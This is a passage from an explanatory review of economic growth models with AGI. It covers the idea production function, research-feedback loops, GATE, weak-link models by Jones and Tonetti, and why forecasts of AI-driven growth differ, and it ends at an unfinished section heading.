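Byrnes expected AI to become cheaper because manufacturers learn as they produce more of it. AI also becomes cheaper and better when researchers find new methods. AGI could do that research itself, so better AI would lead to further improvements in AI. Whether an economy with AGI has a balanced growth path depends on whether this feedback loop fades or keeps getting stronger.

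### The idea production function

Most models of the loop start from one formula:

dA/dt = v R^l A^f

A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make an economy or a technology, and dA/dt is what research adds to it each year. R is research input, meaning researchers and the equipment and computing they use. The constant v only sets the scale. The exponent l is below one if researchers duplicate one another's work. With l at 0.5, for example, doubling the yearly flow of ideas requires four times as many researchers. The exponent f measures how earlier ideas affect new ones, and is positive if old discoveries help researchers make new ones and negative if the easy discoveries come first and leave only hard ones.

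Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

growth of A = v R^l / A^(1−f)

Economists usually take f to be below one, so the bottom of the fraction grows with the stock of ideas, and each further 1 percent improvement takes more research than the last. Growth stays constant only if R^l rises as fast as A^(1−f). In the long run, ideas therefore grow by r = l/(1−f) percent for every 1 percent growth in research input. Erdil and Besiroglu use an r of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, taken from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, research input has to grow by about 3 percent a year for productivity to grow by 1 percent.

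A country can't multiply its human researchers quickly, but it can run more AI researchers by making their software more efficient. Suppose A measures the efficiency of AI software and the number of chips is fixed. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^l / A^(1−f), where the numerator is the extra research effort and the denominator is the growing difficulty of finding anything new. Growth accelerates if l is larger than 1−f, which is the same as r being above one. If l is one and r is 1.5, doubling A doubles the research effort and makes progress 1.59 times as hard, so the growth rate rises by 26 percent. If r is 0.5 instead, progress becomes four times as hard and the growth rate halves.

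Even when r is below one, AI research can make a large difference if the number of chips is growing. Research input then grows at the sum of the growth rates of chips and software, and software's growth rate settles at r/(1−r) times that of chips.

| r | Software growth for each 1% growth in chips |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

A balanced growth path exists in every row except the last. At 0.9, however, software improves nine times as fast as the number of chips grows, which would be hard to distinguish from an explosion over a few years.

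### When output pays for research

Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review applied the same reasoning to a whole economy in which AI can replace workers. In their model, output is Y = A K^b, where A is the stock of ideas and K is the stock of machines, including AI workers. If output doubles, the economy can build twice as many machines and do twice as much research. The extra machines multiply output by 2^b, and the extra research eventually multiplies ideas by 2^0.32. Together they multiply output by 2^(b + 0.32), which is more than double if b is above 0.68, so growth accelerates. The second-Earth argument implies that b is one if machines can do all the work and nothing else is scarce. Growth can therefore accelerate even if r is far below one, because the number of machines also grows.

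This idea was first used to explain past growth. For most of history, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth accelerated. Around 1900, people in richer countries began to have fewer children, and higher output no longer led to more potential inventors. AI would restore the link, since its owners can spend output on more AI systems that do research. The AI researcher Tom Davidson made this case in 2021 and gave explosive growth this century a 30 percent chance, assuming sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They defined explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30 percent above its previous peak.

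Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, replied in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) that such models are very sensitive to the value of b, since growth eventually fades if b is slightly below one but output goes to infinity if it is slightly above. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition is less sensitive, because the return to research leaves a margin of 0.32. Hammond doubted that this margin would last, because he expected the return to research to drift towards zero once AI researchers were plentiful. He compared this to Qatar, where an extra guest worker adds little because employers have an almost unlimited supply.

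The return to research would have to fall a long way to stop the acceleration. If land receives 5 percent of income and investment can increase everything else, b is 0.95 and r only has to exceed 0.05 for growth to keep accelerating. But b falls over time if nothing can replace land well. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, land's share of income reached 53 percent after machines had multiplied 21-fold, so b was 0.47 and r would have to be above 0.53. Hammond's conclusion is therefore easier to defend by arguing that land or energy runs short than by arguing that the return to research falls.

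Hammond also argued that increasing returns in one industry may not mean increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria can invest its profits in better ways of making pizza, but people eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza do not necessarily improve hamburgers. The research he quoted for this point is mostly criticism of early growth models, in which having more researchers permanently raises the growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu used a later kind of model, in which growth slows unless research input keeps growing. The pizza example is still relevant, because r would be lower if researchers had to spread their efforts over more and more products.

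Hammond predicted a faster but temporary period of growth as AI spread, and struggled to imagine 30 percent a year on a sustained basis. Some gains, such as a cure for cancer, can be made only once. He cited the economist Thomas Philippon's finding that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage, with only one break in the American record in 130 years, around 1930. But during that period the only way to turn higher output into more researchers was to educate more people, so the record doesn't test what would happen once AI provided another way. Hammond's disagreement with Erdil and Besiroglu is also narrower than it looks, because one year of 30 percent growth would satisfy their definition, and they thought a short burst of automation might produce it. His objection to their precedent for fast growth, China's roughly 10 percent a year, is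 stronger, since China was catching up with richer countries from a low base.

### Research sectors that help one another

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) divide research into sectors instead of modelling a single stock of ideas, so that progress in one sector can make research in the others more productive. Better AI software might speed up chip design, for instance, and better chips would let companies run more AI researchers. Davidson and colleagues call this a technological feedback loop and combine it with an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, if the combined strength of the two loops overcomes the diminishing returns to ideas.

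Feedback loops that would each fade on their own can become explosive when linked. In this invented example, a 1 percent improvement in software eventually brings a further 0.8 percent in software, and a 1 percent improvement in all other technology brings a further 0.3 percent there. In the last two columns, the loops are linked, so a 1 percent improvement in either also brings a 0.4 percent improvement in the other.

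| Round of improvement | Software, no link | Other technology, no link | Software, linked | Other technology, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 0.80% | 0.30% | 1.20% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.64% | 0.09% | 1.24% | 0.69% |
| 10 | 0.13% | 0.00% | 1.44% | 0.80% |

Without the link, each round is smaller than the one before. With it, the rounds eventually grow by about 2 percent each time, so growth accelerates. If neither sector could sustain itself alone, growth accelerates when the product of the two links exceeds the product of the two sectors' shortfalls from one. Here the product of the links is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the product of the shortfalls is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. If software research came closer to sustaining itself, at 0.95 instead of 0.8, two links of 0.19 each would be enough.

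Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output in the equations, within six years. The example above shows why so little automation outside software can matter. If software research is close to accelerating on its own, small contributions from elsewhere can push it past the threshold.

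A date as close as six years also depends on how fast AI is improving at the start. Suppose that the growth rate of a technology rises in proportion to A^0.15, an exponent picked for illustration. The technology then becomes infinite after 1/(0.15 × initial growth rate) years:

| Initial progress | Years until A becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| 1% a year | 667 |
| 10% a year | 67 |
| Tripling every year | 6 |

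The feedback is equally strong in all three rows. A model based on the pace of AI progress can therefore predict a singularity within a few years, while one based on the productivity of the whole economy would put it centuries away. The simulation also starts from full automation of software research, so the six years begin only when AI companies achieve it. According to Davidson and colleagues, tasks that machines cannot yet do would not prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough.

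### Why another model finds a small effect

Anton Korinek, one of Davidson's co-authors, is also the first author of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute whose model shows almost no effect of AI on research by 2030. The paper sets r at 0.35. This value comes from the same study by Bloom and colleagues as the 0.32 in Erdil and Besiroglu's review, but is slightly higher because Korinek and colleagues measure ideas by their effect on labour productivity and measure research in goods rather than researchers.

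In the most extreme of their three scenarios, AI makes GDP 32 percent higher in 2030 than it would otherwise be. Research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI, so the research budget is also 32 percent larger. If the budget stayed that much larger, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent higher, but by 2030 it is only 0.6 percent higher.

The effect is small because ideas in the model build up slowly. After a permanent rise in research input, the remaining gap in the stock of ideas closes at a rate of 1−f times the normal growth of ideas. With the values Korinek and colleagues use, this is 2.86 × 1.67 percent, or 4.8 percent a year, so half the benefit takes more than 14 years to arrive. With the same exponents, half the benefit would arrive in under three months in a technology that tripled every year.

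The value of r does not explain why the two models disagree, since Erdil and Besiroglu got explosive growth with an even lower value. In the Anthropic Institute model, AI increases research only by increasing GDP. New ideas make people more productive but do not enable AI to take over more tasks. The progress assumed in each scenario already includes any gains from AI improving itself. People also keep doing physical work, so doubling the number of machines does not double the economy. If capital keeps pace, a 1 percent rise in output eventually produces 0.35 percent more ideas and 0.35 percent more output, which in turn adds another 0.12 percent, and so on. The total rise in output, including the initial 1 percent, levels off at about 1.5 percent.

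Korinek and colleagues say their model cannot produce the acceleration that Davidson and colleagues describe, and that its estimate of AI's effect on research is probably a lower bound. The small effect shows that AI would do little for research by 2030 if all it did were increase the research budget, so it is not evidence against an explosion.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, describes in more detail how investment produces AI. The economy puts part of its output into chips, chip factories, data centres and research on hardware and software. This investment increases "effective compute", computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software. Developers use some of it for training, and models trained with more of it can do more kinds of task. The rest runs digital workers that do those tasks. Together with people, other capital and natural resources,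 the digital workers produce more output, part of which pays for the next round of investment.

In the model, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows the future. The model therefore describes how much investment would be worthwhile, rather than how much competing companies would choose. It has no market where buyers and sellers set the price of AI, so it can predict how fast the quantity of AI would grow but not whether the price would settle.

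Epoch AI released the model in March 2025 and reported growth of 2 to 20 times the usual 3 percent a year during automation. Investment in computing could exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. Three months later, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gave more detailed results. Growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent when AI can do between 50 and 70 percent. These results already account for some scarcity of human work, since the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6.

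With its standard settings, the model predicts world growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. This figure is so high because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could take over all their work, reaching that point six months sooner would be worth roughly $25 trillion.

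Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles to test whether sceptics' objections would moderate the model's predictions. In the revised model, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never get beyond 30 percent of tasks, and workers who lose a task never move to another. Growth still reaches 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and becomes explosive around full automation. The first two obstacles together still leave initial investment at about 15 percent of world output, down from 24 percent.

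Potlogea and Ho take the gap between the model and actual investment partly as a sign that the world is investing too little, though they admit that investors may see flaws in the model. One likely flaw is that AI in the model can replace people in every task without robots or other equipment, which makes full automation look much cheaper than it would be. Because the model is so far off about investment in its first year, it is a weak guide to dates. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI calls the results conditional predictions rather than forecasts.

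Other omissions make GATE's predictions too conservative. It leaves out improvements in technology other than AI, and it gives little weight to the technological loop behind Davidson and colleagues' result. Potlogea and Ho explain that software in GATE could become hundreds of times more efficient within a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as 1,000 percent. But AI companies might make rapid software progress long before the rest of the economy was affected.

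### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The ratio r compares growth in ideas with growth in research input, so measuring it requires data on both. If a company's research input grew at 100 percent a year and its software improved at a steady 80 percent, r would be 0.8. Companies have published much more about their progress than about their research input.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models released since 2022, tested on text from its own codebase. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, progress should have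 slowed, because each further reduction in loss takes more computing than the last.

A bend like this would appear if AI were speeding up research, but also if a company were recovering from a mistake. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research to a large stock of unused computing power. The timing supports this explanation, since the bend coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the loss should return to falling more slowly once OpenAI has caught up, whereas if AI is doing more and more of the research, the loss should keep falling as fast or faster. Less than a year of data is too little to tell which explanation is correct. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica,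 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI to contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027, which suggests that the largest effects are still to come.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss also misses progress from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Broader measures of ability are also flawed, because scores can rise faster when developers change methods. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which use more computing to work through a problem before answering. One of its four measures, based on machine learning tasks with only five attempts and no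 outside tools, showed no acceleration.

Tests of whether AI can do research give more direct evidence about the loop. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR on skills that matter for AI research. They found that these skills were improving fast but becoming harder to measure.

Tests of these skills can show that AI increases research input, but even an exact measure would not establish r or which side of the threshold AI research is on. Suppose AI chose experiments so well that a laboratory learned twice as much from the same computing. If r were 0.35, this would eventually increase the stock of ideas by about 27 percent. If r were 1.5, it would multiply the stock by 2.8, even before counting any further gains from the loop. A laboratory must also decide which projects are worth starting, and models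 have done worse than people at this. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other humans.

AI companies might also slow the loop on purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that each company commit to limits, based on loss and other measures, that it would not cross until it could better understand and monitor its models. Kaplan wants to work on shared limits but sees drawbacks in basing them on loss. As Lorica notes, a company that could not improve its pretraining might put more effort into reinforcement learning, or use the wait to find better ways to train. Such a limit could therefore delay the next model while research input and the stock of ideas continued to grow.

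## Growth models in which slow tasks hold back output

In most models that predict explosive growth, AI eventually does every task, or so many that people no longer limit growth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones and several co-authors have studied what happens before that point, when AI may be extremely good at some tasks but people still have to do others that the economy needs.

### Two tasks, one of them slow

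Suppose that an economy needs only office work and care. Machines do the office work, which accounts for 80 percent of spending at first, and people do the care. The two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If we measure every quantity relative to its starting level, then

total output = 1 / (0.8/office work + 0.2/care)

The amount of care never changes, but the machines double their output every year. In the table, every quantity starts at 100.

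| Year | Office work | Total output | Growth that year | Share of spending on care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | – | 20% |
| 1 | 200 | 167 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 400 | 250 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 800 | 333 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 444 | 11% | 89% |
| 10 | 102,400 | 498 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

Even an infinite amount of office work would raise total output only to 500. Care is the weak link, a task that limits total output no matter how much of everything else the economy produces. The price of care rises so fast that care takes up nearly all spending. By year 5, a unit of care is worth about 1,000 times as much office work as it was at the start.

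The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.3, total output could at most double. At 0.8 it could rise up to 625-fold, and at one or above there would be no ceiling.

Weak links also give the AI market a way to reach equilibrium. Measured in units of total output, spending on office work rises from 80 to 125 by year 2, then falls to 49 by year 5 and 2 by year 10. Each machine earns 98 percent less in year 5 than at the start, so investors would stop building machines unless the cost of a machine had fallen as fast. Additional AIs run out of valuable work here because people want more care instead, whereas Byrnes assumed that they would always find some.

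In 1967, the economist William Baumol described how industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming and manufacturing, often end up with a smaller share of the economy, while services, whose productivity grows slowly, take a larger one. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) combines it with automation. In the paper's model, the share of income that goes to machines rises when machines take over more tasks, but falls as the tasks they already do get cheaper.

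These forces can cancel out. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks every year and the elasticity is 0.5, output grows by about 2 percent a year in the long run. Workers still receive around two thirds of income, even though they do a shrinking share of the tasks. An economy can therefore be almost fully automated and still be on a balanced growth path. But this requires automation to proceed at just the right pace, and Aghion and colleagues admit that economists don't know enough about automation to say whether it would.

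### How poor substitutes are tasks?

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the idea to the American economy and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the one between capital and labour, because when firms switch a task from people to machines, capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are.

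They also point to computers. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to owners of computers and related equipment has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, as a low elasticity would predict. But the same share rose in the late 1990s, when computer prices were also falling very quickly, and the textbook price elasticity of 1.44 for computers implies that spending rises as prices fall. The series also ends too early to include most of the recent spending on data centres.

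When the elasticity is low, even extreme automation would raise output only modestly. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, and at an elasticity of 0.3, an infinite amount of it would raise output by less than 1 percent. If machines became infinitely good at all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, output would rise by about 19 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of a related essay by Jones, adds that changes of this size would take decades.

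However, the 19 percent figure assumes that the people who used to do cognitive work do nothing afterwards, because the formula holds all other inputs fixed. If they moved into physical work and were as good at it as the people already there, the same formula would give a rise of 48 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would double. Retraining so many people would take a long time and some would never be as good at the new work, so the true figure probably lies in between.

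### What ChatGPT contributed to the estimates

Jones and Tonetti also tried to measure how much automation has contributed to growth since 1950. In their accounts, a firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. Suppose a task costs $20 either way on the day of the switch, and wages and machine prices stay the same. If the machine improves by 3.6 percent a year, the task costs about $10 twenty years later.

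For any sector, then,

productivity growth = gains common to all tasks + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

In American private business, productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital's share averaged 35 percent. Jones and Tonetti find that the gains common to all tasks were about zero or less, so nearly all the growth must have come from the second term, which requires machines to have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had stopped automating more tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth since then would not have happened, because machines would have kept improving at only the same few tasks.

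To get these results, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what fraction of tasks machines had taken over, which no statistical agency measures. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector that existed in 1950 and still exist today, and to estimate decade by decade how far machines had taken over each one. According to these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

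In the first public version, from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation the key "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers could change. In the March version, they call it a "heroic measurement" and report that if the true rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The actual gap could still be large, but the data would no longer show that it is.

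The size of the gap also depends on the chosen elasticity. The January version reported a gap of at least 5 points in every sector, compared with at least 3 in the March version. The historical data barely changed between the two versions, but Jones and Tonetti lowered the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3.

### A growth explosion that takes decades

The second half of the paper simulates the future from 2020. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more of the work, including research. The return to research, r, is one third, close to the values in other models.

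Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities for the last human tasks. If machines eventually do everything, income becomes infinite and all of it goes to the owners of capital. If people always do 3 percent of the tasks, workers eventually receive all the income, and growth falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the third case, the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

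In the January version, these three futures look almost the same for 75 years. Even on the path that ends in infinite income, output per person is 4 percent above trend by 2040 and 19 percent above by 2060. If this is right, nobody could tell from GDP statistics during those 75 years whether workers will eventually receive all of the income or none of it.

The March version added a case in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry:

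| | January version | March version, past trends continue | March version, whole economy improves like computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Machines improve faster than people by | 5 points a year | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Income per person in 2060 | 19% above trend | 13% above trend | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |
| Strength of feedback (Φ) | 1.40 | 0.95 | 2.06 |

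Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself as the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero. Growth keeps accelerating if Φ is above one. If Φ is below one, the economy approaches a balanced growth path, on which income per person grows by Φ/(1−Φ) percent for every 1 percent of population growth. If population grows by 1 percent a year, income per person therefore grows by 19 percent a year at a Φ of 0.95, 9 percent at 0.9 and 4 percent at 0.8.

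The January version therefore predicted an explosion even in this in-between case, and two months later the model had a balanced growth path instead. Jones and Tonetti give a shortcut that helps to explain the change:

Φ ≈ [0.5% + automation rate / (1 − elasticity)] / current growth of output

With output growing by 3 percent and ChatGPT's automation rate of 1.7 percent, Φ is about 1.3 at an elasticity of 0.5 and just under one at 0.3. If the true automation rate is half as high, Φ drops to about 0.6. The model helps identify which numbers matter, but economists do not know them nearly well enough to say whether this economy has a balanced-growth equilibrium.

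If AI continues past trends, the prediction of a slow start is more robust than the prediction of where growth ends up. An economy growing at 1.4 percent a year with a Φ of 1.4 would take roughly 178 years to reach infinite income. But the slow start also depends on AI doing no more for research than earlier automation did. When Jones and Tonetti added a single 25 percent rise in research productivity to the January simulation, output in 2040 was 22 percent above trend instead of 4 percent.

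In the case based on computers, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Growth reaches 13 percent in a later version of the simulation, which appears in slides for a talk by Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Jones's summary is that growth could explode, but slowly. His example is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after completing a 2005 desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA.

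Weak links exist within jobs too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the work radiologists do besides reading scans. When AI does three quarters of a job, the wage can rise because the remaining quarter can become more valuable, but the wage falls if AI does the whole job, as it may for taxi drivers.

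### Can weak links survive AGI?

Cunningham replies that if some task still needs a person, then by definition AGI has not arrived. He thinks Jones and Tonetti predict modest growth because they expect AGI to be decades away, and he asks why they are so confident about that.

He is right about the definition of AGI. Nobody can consistently say that AGI will arrive soon and that growth will stay modest because machines cannot look after patients or wire a house. The model supports his point, since income becomes infinite when machines do everything. But his reply doesn't help to predict when machines will do everything. Jones and Tonetti say that people will probably keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate deal.

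Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's response to the paper, predicts that by about 2030 AI will outdo people at whichever of these tasks matter for growth. It also predicts general-purpose robots around the same time and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. It points out that the paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI could have had much effect on them. This is a fair criticism of using past automation to predict the next ten years. But the prediction for robots relies mostly on AI's progress at cognitive tasks, and progress at writing software is weak evidence of how soon a robot could rewire an old house.

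Cunningham's reply also doesn't cover non-human weak links. Energy, land or the time a chemical reaction takes could hold back an economy run entirely by machines. Bayesian Investor expects such limits after 2030.

Human weak links could also survive because people may want a human teacher or therapist even if a machine could do the job equally well. Cunningham thinks this preference would affect workers' share of income, while the output of every other good kept doubling. He doubts that the preference is strong, because over the past 200 years people have happily given up local tailors and musicians for factory clothes and recordings.

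The historical point is good, but the two-task example shows why a preference for human work could also matter for growth. If care has to come from a human, the machines' output doubles every year, as Cunningham says, but growth in total output falls from 67 percent to 11 percent within five years. A preference at this level would shorten a growth explosion but not prevent it, because the economy more than quadruples before growth slows that far.

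### Moll and Imas's five conditions

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are already exploding. They also accept that explosive growth is possible in theory, and show that a standard undergraduate growth model produces it with innocent-looking numbers. Their objection is that such models quietly assume five things:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
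2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to make it.
4. AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

The second condition restates the weak-link argument in terms of spending. It fails if buyers turn to goods that still need human contact, messy jobs that machines do badly or scarce physical inputs. The fourth condition is also connected to weak links. In the abstract of a working paper with the same title as the slides, Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, since damage to a single link, such as the financial system, can cause very large losses.

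Moll and Imas believe that all five conditions must hold for growth to reach double digits. If each had an 80 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 33 percent. But the conditions are related. AI that could automate research would probably be good at automating many other things, so the fifth condition makes the first more likely.

Double-digit growth also probably doesn't require all five conditions. In the standard growth model, AI workers costing $15,000 each were enough for growth of 12 to 30 percent a year without better technology. The fifth condition would make growth faster and more likely to keep accelerating, but the case against double-digit growth must depend mainly on the other four.

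Moll and Imas also suggest thinking about how rich people will be, instead of how fast the economy will grow. For Americans to be twice as rich in 15 years, growth would have to average 4.7 percent a year. If it started at 2 percent and rose steadily, it would have to pass 7 percent by the end. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This comparison shows how large a claim double-digit growth is, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. China's economy grew at about 10 percent a year, enough to roughly quadruple in 15 years, and that would have sounded absurd beforehand, though China was catching up with richer countries.

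They think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4 to 5 percent is a much more reasonable baseline, though they say this is not a forecast. They have made a public bet that real GDP per person in the United States will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They could win the bet even if their claim about double-digit growth were wrong, for example if growth reached 12 percent in 2032.

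### Why the forecasts are so far apart

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth. The lowest is 0.07 percentage points, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, and the highest is 30, from Epoch AI's GATE model. Others come from the bank Goldman Sachs, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, and the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Some figures refer to productivity and others to GDP, but this hardly matters when the estimates differ by a factor of 400.

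| Estimate | Points added to yearly growth | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | Firms profitably automate 4.6% of tasks in ten years |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | AI affects about 10% of GDP, later 15% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 to 1.3 | AI resembles electricity or the digital boom, or Acemoglu's method with other numbers |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | AI could do up to a quarter of current work, without robots |
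| Korinek and Suh | 18 | Machines can do everything within 20 years |
| GATE | 30 | Investment buys enough computing to automate most tasks within two decades |

Most of the spread comes from the last column. Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI can help with 20 percent of tasks and assumes that firms can profitably automate 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. A 27 percent saving in labour costs on so few tasks cannot add much to growth. Korinek and Suh work out what would follow if all tasks were automated, so a reader could accept both calculations.

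The low estimates are also less independent than they look, because Penn Wharton and an International Monetary Fund study of Europe use the same 23 percent figure as Acemoglu, and a European Central Bank estimate uses his method. When Aghion and Bunel put other published numbers into that method, they got 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times his estimate. At the high end, one of GATE's main authors, Ege Erdil, has said he does not personally expect growth in the United States to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

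Acemoglu's assumptions explain his low estimate, but the Forecasting Research Institute asked the economists in its survey to imagine much more powerful AI. In the survey's "rapid" scenario for 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can navigate any home. Yet the economists expected this to add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which would make the economy only about 45 percent larger after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. Cunningham finds this hard to understand, since the scenario is close to his definition of AGI and leaves another 20 years for AI to improve. He does not think the respondents were averaging over good and bad outcomes, because even their pessimistic forecasts were higher with rapid progress.

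The word "most" may explain part of it. With weak links, an economy in which machines do most tasks is very different from one in which they do all of them. If people always did 5 percent of tasks and the elasticity were 0.3, infinite productivity at the other 95 percent would multiply output by about 3.6, which would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth over 25 years. The economists' forecast is therefore consistent with weak links if firms also adopt AI slowly, but it is hard to reconcile with machines being able to do the remaining tasks by 2050.

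*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also attributes much of the disagreement to weak links, which economists take more seriously than AI researchers do. If that were the whole explanation, a long discussion should bring the two sides closer together. *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026) describes two attempts by the Forecasting Research Institute to do this. In 2022 the institute asked 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The participants read one another's arguments and could earn rewards for predicting what the other group would say. The experts' median stayed at 25 percent, while the superforecasters' fell from 5 to 2.5 percent.

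In a second study, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's arguments well enough to satisfy that side. Their forecasts did not converge either. Asterisk concludes that the arguments on both sides are too weak to outweigh people's initial beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that has little to do with AI. It uses Jones and Tonetti's simulations as an example, because the same model gives ordinary growth under some assumptions and infinite income under others.

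The essay is convincing that arguments have not settled the question, but better data still could. In the March version, growth in Jones and Tonetti's two cases differs by several percentage points as early as 2030. Long before the difference appeared in GDP, researchers could visit workplaces, instead of asking ChatGPT, to check how quickly machines were taking over tasks such as nursing, building work and teaching.

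## A model of the US economy to 2030 with limited supply of capital

AI can take over work only as fast as somebody pays for the chips, data centres and other equipment. In the September 2026 working paper that found AI would have little effect on research by 2030, Korinek and colleagues mainly work out what different paths of AI ability and adoption would mean for output, wages and jobs. They assume that investors supply more capital only at a higher return. In their model of the American economy, there is a price at which the market for capital clears every month, even in a scenario where AI's share of the country's work rises from about 1 percent to 30 percent in three and a half years. How far that price rises largely determines whether the average worker gains or loses.

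The Anthropic Institute, which published the paper, is part of Anthropic, a company that sells AI and benefits if people expect AI to be very productive and the harm to workers to be manageable. The starting estimate of how much work AI affects also comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI. But the equations are public, and 18 outside economists, including Acemoglu, Cunningham, Moll and Restrepo, commented on a draft. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's interactive version for general readers, says the company did not ask them to endorse its conclusions. Several of the economists pointed out that AI might raise the return on capital, and the model now includes this effect.

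### How the market for capital clears

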